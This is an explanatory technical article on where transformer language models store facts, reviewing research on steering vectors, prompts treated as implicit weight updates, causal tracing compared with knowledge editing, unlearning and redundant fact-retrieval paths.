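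This is impressive for such a small adapter, but it provides little evidence about fixed vectors. In most of these tests $\phi$ was the identity, so the adapter multiplied the stream by the matrix $I + W_2 W_1$. That matrix is learned in training and is the same for every input, so it is effectively a weight matrix.

A version with one fixed vector per layer is a better test of the equivalence view. On average it came within 1.7 to 4.7 points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model, so a constant shift in activations reproduced much of the effect of fine-tuning in these models. The largest shortfall was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of nested list operations. This may be because the right change there depends on the input, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

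Training a LoRA adapter and a steering adapter together barely helped at first, because both tended to learn the same directions. This is some evidence for the equivalence view, since training used both kinds of change for the same purpose. The researchers then forced the adapters to write in perpendicular directions. This joint method was the best in three of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and tied for best in two. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, LoRA alone beat it on all three models, once by 5 points. The extra functions the theory allows have therefore made little practical difference so far.

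### A prompt as a change of weights

The equivalence view also covers prompts, which seem to be the clearest case of changing only activations. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that earlier text has the same effect on one token as a rank-one change to the first matrix of the MLP.

The earlier text can reach the current token only through attention. Let $z$ be the vector that attention passes to the MLP without that text, and $z_C$ the vector it passes with it. Leaving aside the residual stream's direct path around the MLP, everything after the MLP's first matrix $W$ depends only on $Wz_C$. We therefore want a change $\Delta W$ that produces the same result from $z$:

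$$(W + \Delta W)\,z = W z_C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,z = W(z_C - z)$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the update by $z$ turns $z^\top z$ into $\lVert z \rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator. With $z$ as the key and $Wz_C$ as the new value, the update is ROME's formula without the part that limits the effect on other keys.

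In a real transformer, the difference $z_C - z$ also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding the difference to the MLP's final bias, where it acts as a steering vector. The effect of a prompt on one token in one block is then a rank-one weight edit plus a steering vector.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and to the normalisation that most transformers use. Goldwaser and colleagues extend it to gated models without biases. In Llama-type models, a rank-one change to the output projection takes the place of the missing bias. If we leave out the rescaling, this change is $(z_C - z)\,m^\top / \lVert m \rVert^2$, which is an adapter with $b = z_C - z$ and $a$ chosen so that $a \cdot m$ is exactly 1 for this token.

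In one test of the idea, Gemma 3 1B was prompted to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. A version with new weights calculated for each token ran without the prompt or the words already written. With 32-bit numbers, it chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it chose the same token 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the formula for calculating the weights raised this to 100%.

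### Why this is not storage

The formula contains $z_C$, so one has to run the model on the prompt before calculating the weight change. The model never performs this calculation, and its weights don't change, so Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit.

The update also differs for each prompt and each token that follows it. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, and a prompt changes the vector (1, 0) to (1, 2) and the vector (0, 1) to (2, 1). The formula gives

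$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } (1, 0), \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } (0, 1)$$

The change for (1, 0) has no effect on (0, 1). Adding both changes to $W$ gives the right result for these two vectors, but it also turns (1, 1) into (3, 3). If the prompt gives any other output for (1, 1), no single matrix can reproduce its effect on all three vectors. A stored fact has to work for new questions, but this update works only for the token it was calculated for.

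The theorem also holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model, so it can't be used to work out what training stored in them. It doesn't show where the prompt's information is held either. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that in theory one could put the whole effect of the prompt into the last layer. They add that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer learns from its prompt in this way.

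### Making a prompt permanent

These temporary updates can be combined into a single lasting one, with some loss of accuracy. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) collect the updates for a set of examples and find the one vector and one matrix per layer that fit them best. The best vector is again a difference of averages, here with and without the instruction. The matrix is the least-squares solution and, like a MEMIT edit, combines many rank-one changes.

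A test on Gemma 3 1B compared the patched model, prompted without the instruction, with the original model, prompted with it.

| Task | Original model with instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall 4 invented word pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Recall 32 invented word pairs | 100% | 91% |

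This is storage in the ordinary sense, because the change stays in the weights and works on questions that were not among the examples. The result for capitals is surprisingly poor, given that the original model could already name most of them and the patch mainly had to replace the instruction. The invented pairs were new information, and the weights stored most of them. But recall dropped sharply when the question format differed from the one used to calculate the patch.

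## Does tracing a fact show where it is stored?

Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested, so the two results seem to confirm each other. But the researchers compared averages over many facts, and a stricter test would check individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a particular fact, then a fact that traces to layer 17 should be easier to change there than at layer 6.

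### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT can successfully edit this model in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact and layer, they divided the indirect effect from tracing by the total effect. The result is 0 if restoring the MLP outputs around that layer repairs none of the damage from the noise, and 1 if it brings back the right answer's full probability. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) and calculated

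$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 51% scores 0.5, or half the possible improvement.

Editing worked at almost every tested layer, including layers where tracing effects were small. The average editing score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change at layer 6 (a correlation of −0.13), but the correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

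Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores one can predict from each piece of information:

| What one knows about an edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer it changed | 94.7% |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because edits nearly always succeeded at eight of the nine layers. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the failures at layer 28, which left little for tracing to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts varied much more, but tracing predicted those badly too. For those scores, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, tracing explained 0.1%, and the two together explained 30.3%.

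The design has other limits. The researchers restored five neighbouring layers at a time, so tracing locates a fact only roughly, and their main results use only the rewrite score. They repeated the analysis with windows of ten layers, other scores, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL, and reached the same conclusion each time. They also looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a match should be easiest to find. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained. All the tests used short English prompts about simple facts, in models of at most six billion weights.

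The best layer to edit also depends on the goal of the edit. When Hase and colleagues tested whether an edited model could still predict its own earlier descriptions of the subject, editing later layers generally worked better than editing earlier ones, the reverse of the trend on most of their other measures.

### Making the editing task more like tracing

Tracing and editing might disagree because they are different tasks. Tracing recovers a true answer from a noisy prompt, whereas ROME inserts a false answer into a model given a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing task. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the right answer is Spain. The last two columns show how much of the variance in rewrite scores can be explained when the edit fine-tunes five neighbouring layers.

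| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Clean | Make "Sweden" more likely | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely | 42.4% | 43.6% |
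| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The result for Fact Erasure is especially surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help with deleting it. Only Fact Forcing shows some link with tracing. Fact Amplification has the same aim but uses a clean prompt, and tracing is less informative about it, so the noise must be responsible for the link. Tracing and Fact Forcing both involve compensating for a damaged subject vector, so it makes sense that similar layers help with both.

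Even with Fact Forcing, tracing added only about three percentage points, and less than one when the researchers used ROME or MEMIT instead of fine-tuning. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, because people don't need models to answer questions about scrambled names.

### What tracing still shows

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. On this account, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. But they note that swapping two layers of a transformer badly damages it, so the depth at which information enters the stream should matter. Redundant paths through the network are another possible explanation.

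They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it correctly identified the subject's last token as the best one for ROME to edit. They add that this comparison also rests on averages, and that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence.

### Why averages can agree when single facts don't

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), which describes a newer editing method, traces facts in six models and edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effects were largest in layers 2 to 8.

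Some recent studies also found that edits work better where tracing effects are larger. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better and more specific edits at the layers and words with larger average tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of one such model, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rise and fall almost together (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked in later layers, where tracing effects were no longer large.

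These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because agreement between layer averages says little about individual facts. Here is an invented example with two facts and two layers:

| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 98% | 97% |
| Fact B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100% | 95% |
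| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 99% | 96% |

On average, tracing effects are larger and edits work better at layer 6. But fact B has its larger tracing effect at layer 20 and is easier to edit at layer 6. At each layer, the fact with the larger tracing effect is harder to edit. Tracing could therefore help an engineer choose a default layer to edit in a model without showing where that model stores a particular fact, such as the Space Needle's location.

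The layer to which a fact is traced can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. The weights are the same for all three prompts, so a fact stored in one layer can't have moved. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the traced layer partly reflects how a prompt leads the model to use the fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Knowledge Localization* that assigning each fact to a fixed set of knowledge neurons may be too rigid, and propose that the relevant neurons depend on the query.

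### Grammar neurons and equivalent statements

The neurons may not store anything as specific as a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the methods for finding and editing facts to grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

The scoring method that Dai and colleagues used for facts also identified one neuron in BERT for plural words and another for singular ones. It picked out the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and for none with "this" or "that". Switching that neuron off also made other plural words, such as "two" and "several", less likely. But it did the same to "scattered", which is more common with plurals but can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore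 seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The grammar neurons were about as localised as the fact neurons and were mostly in the same upper layers. Editing them had a limited effect on BERT's choices. The largest drop in its accuracy on the sentence pairs was from 100% to 94.8%.

Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits carry over to equivalent statements. To test symmetry, they edited the model's facts about countries' capitals. For example, they changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome and checked whether the model now preferred "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". To test synonyms, they edited people's fields. For example, they changed Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics and checked whether the model now preferred "linguist" to "philosopher". They used 703 capitals and 568 people.

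| Model and test | Success on the edited statement | Success on the equivalent statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, symmetry | 99.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, synonyms | 99.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, symmetry | 100% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, synonyms | 100% | 58.4% |

The symmetry test is somewhat unfair. The edit doesn't imply that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy, so "Italy" is still a reasonable answer. The synonym test doesn't have this problem, and on it the edits carried over only a little more than half the time. In another example, ROME made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

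Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their argument is persuasive if knowledge has to include what follows from a fact. It is weaker against the claim that MLPs store associations, because a memory keyed by subject works in only one direction. Finding grammar in the same layers also doesn't show that the facts are stored elsewhere.

They agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing is less informative than it first seemed. Meng and colleagues had described a pattern in which MLPs act early and attention acts late, but they did not find it for grammar or for some facts. However, they reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change its behaviour. They think researchers have focused too narrowly on MLPs and need to study the whole circuit that produces an answer.

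### What a successful edit shows

Suppose layer 17 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle" whenever a prompt mentions the Space Needle, and layer 6 adds nothing relevant. An engineer edits layer 6 so that it adds 5 to the score of "Paris". If layer 17 is unchanged, the model now answers "Paris", even though layer 6 never stored the old fact and layer 17 still does. Undoing the edit restores the answer "Seattle".

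A successful edit shows that changing one part of the model is enough to change the answer, not that this part stored the old answer. Switching a component off shows whether the answer depends on it, but that doesn't prove storage either. A layer that only detects the name "Space Needle" could be essential to the answer without storing anything about Seattle.

Researchers can at least check whether editing a chosen location works better than editing a random one. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong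 evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch used better edits. They trained a rank-one adapter restricted to the 16 chosen heads, and it worked about as well as training all the heads. But adapters restricted to random heads often did just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the full result, although none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false.

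The likely reason is that training supplies the information. The adapter learns from examples which answers are truthful, and the head only has to pass the effect on to later layers. The same is true of ROME, whose inserted vector comes from gradient descent. Wang and Veitch studied attention heads and a general behaviour, so their numbers don't transfer to facts in MLPs, but the same control is useful for studying those facts.

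### When researchers choose the storage place themselves

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights store a fact, so it is hard to tell whether a localisation method has failed or location doesn't matter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the fact's location in advance. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular information and leave the rest intact.

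The researchers trained a model on questions about invented authors. They then picked a random 10% of the columns in its MLP output projections and taught the model further facts by changing only those columns. To remove these facts, they trained either the same columns or a different random 10%. Training the same columns did not work significantly better. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining, every $p$-value was above 0.3.

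This is the clearest evidence that a fact can be edited effectively in a place where the model doesn't store it. But both sets of columns spanned the whole model, so the experiment doesn't compare layers. Confining new facts to selected columns is also artificial, and Lee and colleagues say their results may not hold for models trained normally.

Their main measures also test what a model outputs after unlearning, but a model can stop giving an answer that its weights still contain. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that common unlearning methods barely change the columns that encode a concept and mostly suppress their use when the model runs. Whether the information stays gone could therefore depend on where it is actually stored.

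In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with one and seven billion weights to store personal details of invented people in known weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Then they tried to remove the details of three groups using existing methods.

Precision here is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of the unlearning than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A method that was given the right weights scored 0.915, though it suppressed the addresses only slightly better than SimNPO did.

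The researchers then fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other people and tried 200 times to extract each deleted email address. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences. The two methods used different training objectives, so location may not be the only reason for the difference on email addresses.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, avoided that problem by using the same objective everywhere and changing similar numbers of weights at each location. They edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Choosing components by their effect on the final answer, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than updating the whole model. Edits held up better in the MLP layers where a simple classifier could first read the athlete's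 sport from the activations. The researchers tested this by asking multiple-choice questions, and by retraining the model on half of the original facts and checking whether the other half came back.

A fact may be partly localised, but not necessarily in the components that causal tracing identifies. The components with the largest effect on an answer may only read out information that earlier layers have added. Changing those components can leave the information available to a different prompt, while changing the earlier layers leaves later layers less information to recover.

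## Is a fact held in one layer or spread over many?

When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", information about the company has to get from its name to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking parts of the computation. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

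In this account, recall has three steps. MLP layers first add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention then carries the relation ("is owned by") to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention in later layers extracts the answer from the subject's vector.

### The evidence for three steps

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so the head can no longer read from that token. Geva and colleagues used this to stop the last token from reading parts of the prompt, in nine neighbouring layers at a time for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%, so the relation reaches the last token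 before the information about the subject does.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examines what the subject's vector contains by multiplying it by the model's final matrix and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. It then measures the share of these tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Setting the MLP outputs at the subject's token to zero in ten early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

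This is good evidence that early MLP layers supply most of the information about the subject. But the measure counts related words, not correct facts. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok".

For the last step, they looked at what each layer adds at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of cases, at least one attention layer's output favoured the model's final answer over every other token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When attention did this, the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting the answer rather than copying the top-ranked token.

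### Several weak contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined the end of the prompt more closely in the open model Pythia 2.8B. They split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many countries. A third group does both. The MLP layers at the last token also raise the scores of countries in general, with no extra increase for the correct one.

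Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Contribution to the score of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads reading the relation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads reading both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers at the last token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Most rows leave a tie, but their sum clearly favours Italy. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a test for divisibility by 6. A number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, and it passes if it has more than 1.5 points.

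The heads that read the subject do so even when the information they extract is irrelevant. One of them raises the score of "basketball" for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Still, the heads that read the relation show that a component can help produce "Italy" without containing anything specific to the Colosseum.

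### Why removing a component can do so little

Adding up contributions also makes a model harder to break. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in a 7-billion-weight model in two ways. They calculated how much the layer's output adds directly to the score of the model's top token, and how far that score falls when they replace the output with one from another prompt. In most layers, the second number was usually smaller than the first, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose some of their input.

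When one layer's output is replaced, other layers change what they add. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. On average, the compensation was only partial.

Some of this self-repair comes from the rescaling of the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), the first number supports the right answer, and the model divides the vector by its length, 10. The answer's score is then 0.6. Removing a head that added (3, 0) leaves (3, 8). Dividing by 10 would now give a score of 0.3, but the new length is about 8.5, so the score is 0.35. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that rescaling can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount varies a lot.

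Switching off one layer can understate how much the model normally relies on it. If the model still recalls a fact with a layer switched off, that layer may still have been supplying the fact when it was on.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how MLP layers add facts to a subject. They studied a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B names the sport (baseball, basketball or American football) that each of 1,500 athletes plays.

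They first removed the parts of the model that weren't needed for the task. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the athlete's name at the name's last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, move the sport to the end of the prompt. They could replace everything from layer 16 onwards with a classifier built from that head's weights and still get 98% accuracy.

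They also removed the text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy was still 85% using the MLP layers up to layer 6, and up to 94% with more layers. This is strong evidence that the lookup for these facts happens in MLP weights, mostly in about five layers.

The lookup has to be nonlinear. Suppose a neuron just adds a number for the first name to a number for the surname, and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because the totals for the swapped names have the same sum as the totals for the original names.

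The simplest solution would use neurons that each recognise a whole name and write everything the model has stored about that person. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$ is positive only if both parts are present. Three tests counted against this. Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers reduced performance, so the layers build on one another's outputs. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for eight others. The third test measured how far a neuron's activation $f$ depends on the combination of names:

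$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) - f(\text{Michael Smith}) - f(\text{Keith Jordan}) + f(\text{Keith Smith})$$

This measure is 0 for a neuron that only adds, and 1 for a neuron whose activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the others. For neurons that directly affect the head in layer 16, their own nonlinearity typically accounted for only about 23% of the total, and earlier layers had already combined the names.

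The team also considered whether the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. The pure form of this hypothesis failed too. If it were true, a classifier trying to read the sport would have done no better than chance until the lookup began, but its accuracy rose from one layer to the next. One neuron in layer 5 was clearly more active for baseball players, and removing it raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. However, it was also active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

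The Google DeepMind researchers say they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. Their results count against the idea that each neuron is a separate memory. They fit better with the other version of the memory view, in which whole matrices store facts, provided that a single fact can be stored across several successive matrices.

### How much do attention weights store?

Nichani and colleagues proved that attention can store facts in a one-layer transformer, and larger pretrained models may also use it this way. Geva and colleagues examined the value and output matrices of attention heads without running the model on a prompt. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's matrices mapped a subject token to a top-ten list of tokens that included the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly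 in the upper half of the network. The test is approximate because these heads normally read vectors that earlier layers have processed.

Beckmann (2026) argues in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that any learned matrix can recall stored information in this way. But attention usually has about half as many weights as the MLP layers, and its value and output matrices contain only some of those weights. These matrices probably have less room for facts than the MLP layers, though that doesn't establish how training divides facts between attention and the MLP layers.

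The roles of attention and MLP layers may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from several families. Causal tracing at the subject's last token pointed to early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but to early attention layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A second test froze layers at their noisy values, as Meng and colleagues had done, and gave a different result for Qwen. Freezing the most important attention layer reduced the benefit of restoring the subject's vector by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP.

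Choe and colleagues put more trust in a third test, in which they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. Removing early attention from Qwen substantially reduced the number of subject-related words in the model's top tokens, so they conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers. *Fact Finding* suggests that early attention may instead gather the parts of a name, in which case removing it would damage recall even if it stored no facts. The pattern also varies within the Llama family, with early attention mattering more in Llama 3.2 3B and early MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

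### Which layers does one fact need?

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give a particular fact about it. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

They first find out when the subject's vectors are ready, using an operation they call lock. It takes these vectors after layer $\ell$ and copies them into every higher layer:

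$$h_{\text{subject}}^{(\ell+k)} \leftarrow h_{\text{subject}}^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

The higher layers can no longer add anything to the subject, but later tokens can still read it. The researchers look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in the example.

A second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers also run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They then feed Merkel's original token vectors straight into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with activations from the Gates run. If the model still outputs "German", it didn't need Merkel's information in the skipped layers, while "English" means they skipped too many layers.

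Jumping straight to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. They then take layer 4's output and again look for the longest jump that works, which goes to layer 8. After these two jumps, the subject's vectors are

$$h_{\text{subject}} = L_8(L_4(E_{\text{Merkel}}))$$

where $E_{\text{Merkel}}$ stands for the token vectors, and $L_4$ and $L_8$ for everything those layers do. The search stops when locking the result gives the right answer.

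To look for an alternative path, they repeat the search and allow it to continue beyond the layer that the lock test found. They did all this for 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the fact is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
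| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The path lengths count the token vectors as a step, so a typical fact needs about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues call the process non-contiguous. This describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the first paths skip no layers. The alternative paths are longer but skip many more layers. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path also worked when joined to the end of the other.

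The finished vector is often not enough. When the researchers gave it to all the layers above the end of the first path and used the Gates activations everywhere below, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In many cases, later tokens must already have received information from the subject in the lower layers, so recall doesn't divide cleanly into three separate steps.

### What the paths say about storage

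Hochman and colleagues point out that a layer on a path might only prepare the subject's vector for the lookup, or turn the result into a form that later layers can use. If two layers gather the parts of Merkel's name and a third supplies "German", the path has three layers but only one stores the fact. An alternative path could also include that layer.

The method treats each layer's attention and MLP as one unit, so the results can't show which of the two sets of weights holds the fact. This is a particular problem for Qwen, given what Choe and colleagues found in an earlier version.

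The search is also greedy, taking the longest jump available at each step. For example, jumping to layer 8 might leave three more layers to go, when jumping to layer 7 would have left only one. A path it finds may therefore not be the shortest, and it may miss many others, so Hochman and colleagues treat their count of alternative paths as a lower limit.

The researchers don't know whether models use the alternative paths in normal runs or whether the paths are left over from training. The location of the paths depends on the test. When the researchers filled skipped layers with Merkel's most recent vectors instead of those for Gates, the paths' average length hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9.

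Hase and colleagues found that edits can work far from the layer that tracing identifies, and Hochman and colleagues also suggest why. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step the answer depends on, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. This is plausible for early layers, but they didn't test it by editing. It explains less about later layers. Hase and colleagues could edit GPT-J at layer 25 of 28, whereas the first paths in Llama end around layer 5 on average. Unless GPT-J works very differently, an edit that late more likely overrides the old answer than changes a step in its recall.

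The path lengths show that one layer can't produce a fact by itself, though they don't quite rule out one layer storing it. But the sport became gradually easier to read across several MLP layers in Pythia, and Geva and colleagues also found enrichment spread over the early MLP layers. These results make it very unlikely that, as a general rule, each fact is stored in a single layer.

MLP weights may still store facts across several layers, each of which contributes part of the answer. Meng and colleagues had already proposed that the outputs of several MLP layers add up, and MEMIT spreads its edits across six layers. The capacity results fit this view just as well, since capacity depends mainly on the number of weights, regardless of depth.

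### The same fact in different question formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found evidence that a model does not use the same set of weights for every question about a fact, even a set spread over many layers. For each fact and question format, such as an open question or multiple choice, they trained a mask that selected a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. Switching off the set had to impair recall of that fact in that format, while sparing other facts and other formats.

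One experiment in OLMo 2 7B, an open model, used the official languages of countries. Switching off the components chosen for one fact in one format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Replacing the country's name with a placeholder also lowered accuracy, and restoring only the activations of the chosen components recovered 69% to 102% of that loss.

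Each set mattered mainly for one format, so the sets did not behave like interchangeable copies of a fact, where the model could lose one and use another. Elhelo and colleagues found a similar pattern across 105 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during training. When the model could already give a fact in one format, it failed to give it in a second format in 47.9% of the cases they could test, even though it could already handle that second format for other facts.

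Step-by-step reasoning seems to use several of these sets. In a test on the locations of landmarks, switching off the set for the format in use reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging set from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it.

However, the sets may not be where the facts are stored. The restored activations came from a run with the real country name, so they could contain an answer that other weights produced. *Fact Finding* gives some reason to suspect this, because Pythia looked up an athlete's sport from the name almost as well without the preceding text. If other models do the same, different question formats may share one lookup at the subject and differ mainly in how later layers turn the result into an answer.

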